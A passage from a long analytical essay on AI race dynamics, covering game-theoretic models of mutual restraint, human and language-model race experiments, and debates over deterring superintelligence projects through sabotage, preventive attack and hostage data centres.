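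In the model with the safety line, each company learns whether the other has started to race and can change its own speed in response. Faster detection helps here because it leaves a company that cheats with a smaller lead. In the model with permanent halts, each company learns whether the other has stopped, and faster detection can do harm by encouraging both to wait.

In practice, the same measurement may reveal more than one of these things. Two readings of a rival's capability a month apart show how fast it is advancing as well as how close it is. Checking that a large data centre is idle, by contrast, could show that training has stopped but reveal little about the quality of the models inside. If the danger in Armstrong's model is real, monitors should prefer that kind of evidence to a running comparison of the two sides' best models, because it reassures the side that is behind without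 revealing that one more shortcut would win the race.

Companies may be able to avoid the trap of waiting for confirmation by stopping in stages. If each slows down a little, and slows further only when it sees the other do the same, neither has to risk much on an untested rival. Neither of Fudenberg and Koh's papers examines this approach for companies that doubt each other's rationality. Companies in the July model cannot slow down gradually. In the September model they can, but each knows that the other is rational.

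### From companies to governments

Both papers model companies that maximise profits, and say only in passing that the results might also apply to the United States and China. In these models, a company loses only its future profits in a disaster. A government that also counted the deaths of its citizens would have more reason to hold back, as Fudenberg and Koh acknowledge. But a government may also have more reason to race, because it may fear losing its independence if it falls behind, while a company would only earn less.

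The models also assume two players who both know how dangerous the technology is. The September paper further assumes that both can see exactly where the safety line is. Real governments disagree about the danger and about the line. One government could think it was pacing while its rival thought it was far above the line and accused it of cheating. The September paper also fixes the speed of safety progress, although real companies can spend more on safety research.

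Assumptions about the source of the danger can reverse the results. *Racing to Ruin* treats a halt as the end of the risk. Its conclusion considers what would happen if risk persisted after everyone had stopped. A company level with its rival would then want to stop when

growth in profits from its own progress ≤ growth in the hazard / (discount rate + hazard)

If the discount rate is 0.1 and the hazard is 0.1 and growing by 0.05 per time unit, the right-hand side is 0.25, and a company whose progress raises profits at a rate of 0.2 would stop. If the hazard were 0.4 and still growing by 0.05, the right-hand side would be 0.1, and the same company would keep racing. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It is a reason to seek restraint before the background danger becomes severe, because people who expect disaster anyway have less to protect.

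Neither paper models a race that one side can win for good. Profits rise smoothly with capability, and in the September model a company that discovers a breach late can still race in response, so it stays in the contest, a fixed distance behind. If the first superintelligence settles the contest permanently, as supporters of racing often assume, a successful breach leaves no later round in which to punish it, so what matters is the time between a breach and a decisive lead.

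*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries whose restraint lasts, roughly, only if the follower's catch-up time after a secret advance is longer than the delay in detecting the advance and responding to it. As computing power grows, catching up takes less time, so monitors have to work faster to deter cheating. Eventually the monitoring needed may cost more than the two countries are willing to pay, and an agreement that was stable when they signed it breaks down although neither has changed its aims. The paper's payoffs and monitoring costs are illustrative, so it doesn't predict when this would happen. Cheaper monitoring or a growing benefit from cooperation could preserve the agreement.

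## How people and AI models play race games

The formal models of racing assume that players choose the option with the larger expected payoff. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested whether people do this by paying them to play a race game.

Each participant ran an imaginary company and competed online against one other person. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved a company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. They then saw each other's choice and position. Choosing Safe, the game's form of restraint, slowed a company down but did not stop it. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so nobody could plan for the final round. The average race lasted nine rounds.

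Unsafe development also earned more in each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, and players who tied got 50 each. A winner then risked a setback that would erase all its earnings. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that had been Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With a cap of 60 percent, a winner that had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything. A loser faced no setback and kept its earnings from the rounds.

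In a single round this is deadlock, because both players earn more if both choose Unsafe. The prize and the setback can change the game. The table shows a player's expected total if each player sticks to one kind of development. Two Safe players, for example, each get half the prize plus nine rounds at 1 unit, for a total of 59.

| Cap on the risk | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Game |
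|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| **60%** | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| **90%** | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

At the 60 percent cap, a player should choose Safe only if it is at least 68 percent confident that its rival will do the same. At the 90 percent cap, it needs to be only 3 percent confident. Players who compared expected payoffs should therefore have behaved very differently at the two caps.

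### The planned results

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions in May 2024, before they collected any data. They expected less Unsafe play at the 90 percent cap than at the 60 percent cap, and they expected people's general appetite for risk to predict how they played. To measure that appetite, they first had each participant choose one of six gambles, ranging from a sure 28 units to a coin toss between 2 and 70. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished.

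Both predictions failed. Participants chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time at either cap, and their choice of gamble barely predicted how they raced.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent cap after seeing the first results. People chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time under that cap. The lower risk may explain this, but the researchers also ran the three caps on different dates with rather different people. South Africans made up 69 percent of the group with the 10 percent cap and 23 percent of the group with the 60 percent cap. The difference between the caps is no longer statistically significant in an analysis that adjusts for nationality and treats the two players in a pair as linked.

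Fernández Domingos and Han built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. The possible strategies include copying the rival's last move. The standard version predicted people's behaviour badly, with players choosing Unsafe about 99, 98 and 2 percent of the time at the three caps. The model came close to what people did only when it included a good deal of random behaviour and a weak link between a strategy's payoff and how far it spread.

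Players may have chosen Unsafe so often partly because even one Unsafe choice could win the race at little risk. In a nine-round race at the 90 percent cap, a player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who never did would win by half a step, with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. That is worth about 99 units, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout. Armstrong's teams have the same incentive to take a small risk to get ahead.

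### The exploratory results

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than the results of planned tests, because researchers who look for enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it in the next round were about 2.3 times as high. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose Safe or Unsafe, that raises the probability of choosing Unsafe from 50 percent to about 70 percent. But in the preregistered statistical model, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, the estimate shrinks by more than half and just misses the usual threshold for significance. That model may underestimate copying, because two players who copy each other's Unsafe choices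 also look like a reckless pair.

The paper's title refers to a second pattern, that people took more risks when they fell behind, but the evidence for it is weak. The pattern appears when both players chose Safe in the previous round, and it is statistically significant only if the analysis also controls for each player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.113 otherwise). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates suggest the opposite, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Roussel's model predicts that, in its Subversion world, the player who is behind will be reckless and the one ahead will be cautious, but this experiment gives that prediction little support.

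### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, put seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic into the same race. Each model played copies of itself in 30 two-player races. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices for people and for the five models with figures at every cap. The figures for people leave out the first round.

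| | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| **GPT-5-nano** | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The other two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose Unsafe 22 and 33 percent of the time over the first five rounds at all three caps, compared with 56 percent for people. Opus 5 chose Unsafe nearly always at the lowest cap and almost never at the highest. A player that chose Unsafe only at the 10 percent cap, where the game is deadlock, and held back in both stag hunts would also average 33 percent. Opus 5 therefore behaved much more like the players in formal theory than people did. But governments can't count on a rival that reasons as they do, while a model playing a copy of itself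 has one.

People's play also varied more than that of Opus 5 or GPT-5-nano, which the averages don't show. Pham and colleagues used a program to group the first five rounds of every player's race by similarity. Human races appeared in all eleven of the resulting groups, while all of Opus 5's fell into two and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. GPT-5.4-nano also played differently from people, even though its average of 54 percent nearly matches theirs. A rival's last move was by far the best predictor of what a person would do next, but it barely helped predict GPT-5.4-nano's next move. A researcher who replaced sixty people with sixty runs of one model would get something closer to sixty samples of one player.

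The models were also easy to steer. Pham and colleagues added a sentence to the instructions describing the company's executive at one of six levels, from cautious to keen on risk. Going from the most cautious level to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, and by 82 points for Opus 5. Among people, measured appetite for risk had no visible effect. If an official asked a model whether to race, a few words about the official's temperament could therefore determine the answer.

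The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller and much weaker model that was not one of the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 37 percent about the current state of the race and 17 percent about expected payoffs. Its choices also changed with the cover story, even when the rules were the same. It never chose Unsafe when the instructions described a technology race, but did so up to a third of the time with other stories. The seven larger models may understand the game far better, but their choices alone are not enough to show that.

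Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five players, using the two small OpenAI models. Armstrong and colleagues' theory suggests that adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent, so neither model's rate rose steadily. But the payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races are a poor test of the theory.

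### A defence minister's choice

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 short scenarios about dangerous uses of AI. Many involve states or armies, whereas the race experiment never mentions governments. Another model, GPT-5.1, wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks, and each has the structure of a simple game such as the prisoner's dilemma or chicken. The models made a single choice in each scenario, again playing against copies of themselves, and reached the outcome with the highest combined payoff 61 percent of the time.

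In one scenario, the model advises the defence minister of a mid-sized state that is negotiating with its main rival over autonomous weapons. The minister's country already flies prototype drones that can find and kill people without human approval. If both countries accept verifiable limits, they stay roughly level. If only one does, the other gains control of the skies. If both accelerate, they get an expensive arms race and a constant risk of misfires. In this prisoner's dilemma, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits.

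The same split runs through the whole collection. These are the shares of cooperative outcomes for four of the models.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 98% | 70% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 59% | 31% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 18% | 85% |
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 2% | 20% |
| **Average of all 15** | 47% | 57% |

A player guided by payoffs should cooperate more in a stag hunt, where cooperation is the best reply to a cooperative rival. Gemini 3 Flash did, but Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 cooperated less. Perhaps this was due to caution, since not cooperating is the safer choice in a stag hunt.

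Cobben and colleagues count cooperation as success, but a minister might not, because Opus 4.5's advice works well if the rival gets the same advice but leaves the minister's country exposed if the rival consults Grok. When different models played each other, results fell by an average of six points, and the most cooperative models accounted for most of the drop.

Much of the models' cooperation depended on how the game was presented. When Cobben and colleagues added the payoffs as numbers, the share of best joint outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken fell by about 11 percentage points. When they removed the story and left only the numbers, the models defected in about 91 percent of prisoner's dilemmas. A model could therefore give a ministry opposite advice depending on whether the ministry described its problem in words or sent a payoff table.

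They also told six of the models that an institution, such as a mediator or binding contracts, was available to help. A trusted mediator who privately recommends a move to each side helped most, raising the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points. Messages and binding contracts helped a little overall but made outcomes worse in the game of chicken, where mutual crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent with messages and 38 percent with contracts. Models that expected the other side to swerve often drove straight on. The mediator was only a paragraph in the instructions, and the models took its trustworthiness for granted, which the United States and China would not do.

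### From small stakes to governments

The 100-unit prize in the race experiment was worth £2. The result doesn't show that governments would take the risky option 56 percent of the time, or that they would ignore the difference between a 60 and a 90 percent chance of ruin. People playing for so little money on a 20-minute task have little reason to work out expected payoffs, while a government can employ analysts to do it. But the British planners of the Seistan railway had real stakes and plenty of time, and they still overlooked mutual restraint. The experiment is a reason not to rely on exact thresholds, because people may cross one without changing what they do.

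Copying a rival's moves is more likely to carry over to real races. People often do it in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Plous's laboratory players also responded to a rival's concessions. The superpowers sometimes did it too, as when the United States resumed nuclear testing within two weeks of the Soviet Union. If rivals copy each other, one reckless release can make the next more likely, and visible restraint may also spread.

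Role-playing games come closer to real decisions. Intelligence Rising typically has four teams, which play governments such as China and the United States and companies such as OpenAI for four to five hours (Axios, *Seeing the future of AI*, 2025). *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of the people who ran 43 games over four years. Such evidence is good for noticing moves that a two-button experiment rules out, but it cannot show what caused them. Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to make the game much shorter had failed, so it would be hard to run the hundreds of games that a controlled comparison needs.

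The race experiment also differs from the AI race in who bore the risk, and higher stakes would not fix this. Only a winner, or players who tied, could suffer a setback, so anyone who stayed Safe and lost was protected from the rival's gamble. In the AI race, loss of control would ruin the careful side as well. This shared risk removes one reason for restraint, but it also makes joining a race more dangerous, because each reckless player adds a chance of disaster for both. If any setback had wiped out both players, the confidence needed to choose Safe at the 60 percent cap would have fallen from 68 to 46 percent. The participants probably would not have noticed, since they played no differently when the figure fell from 68 to 3 percent.

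## Stability by threat: from nuclear deterrence to sabotage of AI projects

In the race experiment, a player whose rival was pulling ahead could only speed up or accept defeat. A government could also disable its rival's project, as both countries do in Root's one-shot model. Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could deter countries from racing ahead, much as the threat of retaliation deterred the nuclear powers from attacking each other.

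### Mutual assured destruction

Suppose two countries each have 1,000 nuclear warheads, and a surprise attack by one would destroy 95 percent of the other's. The victim would still have 50, enough to destroy the attacker's largest cities. Strategists call forces that can hit back after an attack *second-strike forces*. Submarines are the best example, because an attacker would have to find them all at once, and Fearon doubts that even advanced AI could do that.

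The attacker must also expect the victim to retaliate, but need not be certain that it will. If the attacker would lose a hundred times more from the destruction of its cities than it could gain by disarming its rival, a chance of retaliation above about 1 percent makes the expected loss larger than the gain. When both countries have second-strike forces, neither gains by attacking, and neither has to fire early in a crisis, because enough of its weapons would survive a first strike. This condition is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

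A nationwide missile defence would undermine nuclear deterrence. A system able to stop 50 warheads would do little against an attack by 1,000, but it could stop the few that a country had left after a first strike. A country with such a system might then strike first and escape retaliation, so a rival would see the defence as preparation for an attack. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned nationwide defences for this reason. It allowed each superpower to protect only its capital and one field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each, which left most of its people exposed. A 1974 protocol cut the two areas to one. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

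MAD gave both sides a reason not to fire their weapons, but no clear point at which to stop building them. The number of warheads a country needs depends on how many would survive a rival's attack. If more accurate missiles raised the share destroyed from 95 to 99 percent, a country with 1,000 warheads would be left with 10 instead of 50, and it would need 5,000 to be left with 50 again. Missiles with several warheads made this worse. If it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo, an attacker needs two single-warhead missiles for each silo, whereas one missile with ten warheads can destroy five. The treaty did not restrict such missiles, and the Soviet stockpile kept growing for another fourteen years.

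Neither government fully accepted being vulnerable. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for RAND, Mazarr writes that both explored weapons and doctrines suited to a first strike, although he thinks senior leaders always understood that large-scale nuclear strikes were futile.

### From cities to data centres

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, proposed a similar balance for AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang had told Trump a few weeks earlier that America must win the AI war. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the system would threaten its survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, and that the expectation of sabotage would deter states from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction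 (MAIM). They say that states are already in this situation and should try to make it more stable.

The threat is mainly against AI projects rather than cities. It forms an *escalation ladder* of increasingly severe steps, with covert sabotage near the bottom, followed by open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis explains in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether a mild step is enough.

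The clearest trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do research on better AI without human involvement. Each state must be able to detect when a rival has started one, tell it apart from ordinary AI work, and disable it in time. Each must also leave its own projects open to sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) advises against protecting AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation, which applies the reasoning of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that governments that favour MAIM should put data centres in remote places, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to war.

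MAD, however, discourages first strikes, while MAIM relies on them, because a state that waited until its rival had superintelligence would be too late. Mazarr objects that this reverses the source of Cold War stability. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. But Iran, unlike the United States, China and Russia, had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

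| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A nuclear attack | Fully automated AI research, which may arrive by degrees |
| **Visibility** | Radar and satellites detect missile launches | Large data centres are visible, but the work inside them is not |
| **Ability to carry out the threat** | Surviving warheads would almost certainly destroy cities | Sabotage may only delay a project |
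| **Control of escalation** | Very little once nuclear war begins | The ladder starts with small steps, but could end in nuclear war |
| **Time to act** | Minutes to judge a warning, but second-strike forces can also reply later | Months or years by some estimates, days or weeks by others |

### Knowing when to act

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make MAD work, and judge that MAIM lacks four of them and may lack the other three. The missing features include a clear trigger. A nuclear attack on a city is unmistakable, but a country can automate AI research one task at a time, without ever taking a step big enough to justify an attack. In September 2026, Amodei described a point somewhere along that path when he wrote that AI was helping to build its successors.

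Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. The example supports their point about vague threats, but everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas a data centre that began an intelligence recursion might look no different from outside.

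AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a state could miss a rival's real advance or mistake normal activity for one. To illustrate the second mistake with invented numbers, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival starts a recursion this year. Intelligence services would detect a real one 90 percent of the time, but raise a false alarm in 10 percent of the years without one. The chance of a true alarm is then 4.5 percent and the chance of a false one is 9.5 percent, so about two in three alarms would be false.

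A state might attack even if an alarm is probably false. If ignoring a real recursion would do it twenty times as much harm as a needless attack, it should act on any alarm that has more than a 1 in 21 chance of being true. If a needless attack would be just as harmful, because it could start a nuclear war, the state should wait until an alarm is more likely true than false. Fear of escalation therefore prevents some needless attacks, but it also makes the threat to attack less believable. Leaders who thought a rival was about to dominate them permanently would be closer to the first case. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) expected each side to study the other's AI with near-paranoid intensity, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

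Hendrycks and Khoja argue that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM. Frightened governments with poor information would consider sabotage even without MAIM, they say, and MAIM at least adds talks, agreed steps and inspections. That is a good defence of inspections, but it's less clear how states would get them. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state could demand inspections by threatening to sabotage its rival's projects. Abecassis calls this circular, because the threat is supposed to apply when the rival crosses a certain line, which the state cannot detect without inspections.

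He also fears that a recursion could move too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence. Abecassis would rather draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Both are easier to see than research, and an earlier line would leave more time to respond. But it would hold up useful AI as well as dangerous AI, and it would have been easier to draw before both countries filled huge data centres with chips.

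### Whether losing a project is enough of a threat

Developers save versions of a model during training, so Abecassis expects many attacks to destroy only the work done since the last good version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of those it could have reached. In war games that Abecassis describes, the United States and China often covertly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but did not stop them. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

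Hendrycks and Khoja think that AI projects are much easier targets than this suggests. The most advanced training needs enormous data centres that give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Security at most labs is lax, only a few suppliers can make the best chips, and fixing these weaknesses would take time that a racing country does not want to lose. The critics may also overestimate how much damage sabotage has to do, since a follower can prevent a monopoly without destroying the leader's project. If the American lead is six to nine months, a six-month delay would remove most of it, though China might have to cause another delay later.

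Rehman and colleagues raise a more basic objection. A state that obeys the threat gives up its project, and a state that ignores it and suffers an attack also loses its project. It may as well try. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, racing alone was worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, and suppose that a successful attack simply puts the cheating state back where it would have been under mutual restraint. Cheating is then worth

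4(1 − s) + 3s = 4 − s

which is more than 3 unless sabotage is certain to succeed. If an attack also costs the cheating state an additional amount K, cheating is worth 4 − s(1 + K), and the threat deters it when

s > 1 / (1 + K)

With K at 0.25, sabotage must have more than an 80 percent chance of success. With K at 1, the figure is 50 percent.

Some of this additional loss would be money wasted on the failed project. The rest would have to come from more severe steps on the escalation ladder. Strategists distinguish *deterrence by denial*, which persuades a rival that its attempt will fail, from *deterrence by punishment*, which makes the rival worse off even if the attempt succeeds. Abecassis argues that denial is usually more stable, but that sabotage is too unreliable for denial alone to work. If so, MAIM would depend on punishment, including attacks on targets other than AI projects.

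The victim of sabotage can also threaten to escalate. Wildeford and Delaney point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case they would not carry out the sabotage, and American leaders might guess that they wouldn't.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat helps even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and might choose a safer method than a recursion to avoid an attack. If it refused to negotiate and continued, others would learn something about its intentions. These effects could slow a race, but they do not amount to stable restraint.

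The threat of sabotage is a stronger deterrent when both states already fear losing control of AI, so a threat too weak to deter a confident state may be enough. In the earlier example with a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, racing alone was worth only 3.3 instead of 4. If K is 1 and sabotage comes before any catastrophe, a 23 percent chance that the sabotage succeeds is then enough to deter cheating.

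Delaney estimates that deterrence by sabotage has about a 25 percent chance of success, where success means only that AI development slows by at least six months. The estimate is the product of three probabilities, all one researcher's guesses: a 70 percent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that it will then use sabotage effectively, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war.

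### Preventive attack

Under MAIM, the trailing state usually sabotages the leader, but the leader may have more reason to attack. A *preventive* attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a *pre-emptive* attack responds to a threat that seems imminent. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* develops a framework for judging when AGI might lead states into preventive war. In the version published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they found the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but thought a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

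That is plausible, because the first state with AGI might have powerful new weapons and only a few months before others caught up. A follower would have to attack a stronger rival while still unsure that AGI would matter so much. If Burdette and Demelash are right, a doctrine that makes attacks on AI projects acceptable could help the leader more than the follower, because the leader could attack to lock in its lead and call it self-defence.

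According to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), the Center for a New American Security in Washington has already raised a version of this proposal, the possibility of striking Chinese data centres to stop China from reaching AGI first. Critics widely called the idea reckless. Wildeford and Delaney had argued that governments regard missile strikes on data centres as unacceptable. That taboo is already weaker, since Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, although neither of those countries has nuclear weapons.

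Countries with little AI of their own may be the most desperate. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it could no longer hope to disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their models.

All these dangers depend on what leaders believe. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, saw a dilemma in Burdette and Demelash's work for anyone who advises governments. Leaders who understand how much AI could change the world may be more willing to fight over it, yet few people would want to leave them uninformed. The models of restraint raise the same problem, because telling a government that superintelligence could escape human control gives it a reason both to stop its own project and to attack somebody else's.

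### Protecting AI projects instead

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Because neither would fully trust the promise, each would also watch the other closely, avoid falling far behind, and make its own AI systems hard to knock out by dispersing them, hardening sites and keeping spares. Like Mazarr, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on the Cold War and recommend resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. A country that could ride out whatever its rival did with AI would have less reason to strike first, just as a country with second-strike nuclear forces does.

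Mazarr's plan and MAIM lead to opposite advice on whether to harden AI sites. If the United States moved its best AI into hardened, dispersed sites, Mazarr would think it no longer had to fear a surprise attack, while Hendrycks and Khoja would see a possible bid for dominance. Beijing would have to decide which it was without being able to see what the computers inside were doing.

Whether AI projects should be protected from sabotage depends on how suddenly superintelligence arrives. Mazarr expects it to come in many small steps, with progress much faster in some fields than in others, so that nobody gains complete dominance at any single moment. In that case sabotage is unnecessary and protection does little harm. But he was writing before the acceleration that Amodei described in September 2026. If one project did leap ahead, protected sites would shield the project that everyone else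 most needed to stop.

### Plan A and hostage data centres

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on in July, takes the idea of mutual vulnerability much further. This scenario, also called Plan A, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains how the two countries would enforce the agreement. The United States would put almost all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them coded permission. If one side cheated, the other would cut off the permission and destroy the data centres. The plan's name for this is "mutually assured compute destruction".

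Plan A needs such a drastic threat because it pauses improvements in AI software while letting computing power grow. The longer the agreement lasted, the less time there would be to catch anyone cheating. By Forethought's figures, computing power would rise about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. One that would have taken a year in 2030 would therefore take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

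Forethought doubts that either country could detect a breach and destroy the data centres quickly enough, but it worries most about whether either would choose to. If the United States cheated and China carried out the threat, China would lose its own data centres too. To prevent quick rebuilding, the two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that by then did much of the world's work.

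China would even end up weaker relative to the United States. Under the plan, it would have a little more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but only a tenth as many of the chips that each country would keep in storage, out of its rival's reach. Deterrence in this case could protect a country that cheats, because its rival might leave it alone for fear of losing its own data centres, much as nuclear powers leave each other's cities alone.

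As a possible remedy, Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, as the Soviet Perimeter system was meant to do for nuclear retaliation, but a false alarm could destroy most of the physical economy. Forethought currently leans towards limiting chips and factories first and letting software improve slowly, because cheating would then take longer and there would be less to destroy.

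Monitoring is also a long way off. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan aims to cover about 99 percent of the world's AI computing power and that, according to the plan's own assessment, many of the necessary systems do not yet exist.

### Restraint or a first strike

A follower that relies on sabotage may also have to use it early, before the leader's AI finds and repairs the software flaws that an attack would exploit. That pushes the follower to act when it has the least evidence. A leader that expects this has a reason to hide its work, or to hurry past the point where anybody could stop it. Nuclear powers with submarines at sea have no such reason to hurry, because waiting doesn't weaken their ability to retaliate.

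Reliable inspections would relieve much of this pressure, since a follower that expected to learn of a breach in time could wait. The threat of a limited response would then make cheating less attractive, particularly to a state already afraid of losing control of its AI. Without inspections, governments would have to guess when a rival had become too dangerous, and threats of sabotage seem more likely to start a conflict than to prevent a race.

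## Where the nuclear analogy holds and where it fails

Fermi and Rabi thought that a pledge against the hydrogen bomb would need no inspectors, because other countries would notice a test. To apply their conclusion to superintelligence, someone would have to show that building it also requires a step that rivals can hardly miss. An analogy supports a conclusion when the two cases share the features on which that conclusion depends, even if they differ enormously in other ways.

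In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and responds to the common objection that AI and nuclear weapons are too different to compare. Hatz argues that some uses of the comparison require little similarity. For example, deterrence theory supplies a vocabulary, and failed policies serve as warnings. That is true, but a vocabulary is not evidence that a policy will work. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) uses nuclear arms control as its main model partly because military AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, and partly because AI researchers already have intuitions about deterrence. Neither reason shows which controls would work for AI, since a pandemic could also kill on that scale but would require different controls from nuclear weapons.

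The table lists the main differences and how each affects mutual restraint, which here means an agreement not to build superintelligence.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI | Effect on mutual restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Military | Almost anything | Harder, because both sides give up civilian gains |
| **Builders** | Governments | Mostly companies | Mixed |
| **Number of players** | Two superpowers with most of the warheads | Two leading countries and many smaller developers | Harder as AI gets cheaper |
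| **Visibility** | Satellites can count launchers | Satellites can see data centres but not capabilities | Harder |
| **Scarce input** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips | Similar for now |
| **Source of danger** | Use | Use and development | More reason to stop, but less time to agree |
| **Control** | A bomb has no aims of its own | A system may escape its owner | More reason to stop |
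| **Equal strength** | Stalemate | Possibly a contest that one side wins for good | Harder if a small lead can become permanent |

### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, rejects the term "arms race" because, he argues, AI is not a weapon and is more like electricity or the combustion engine. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), he also applied a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who held that competition in an arms race makes two rivals' military spending grow abnormally fast. Ordinary growth is 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 percent. An outside estimate put American military spending on AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre still put AI's share at roughly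 1 percent.

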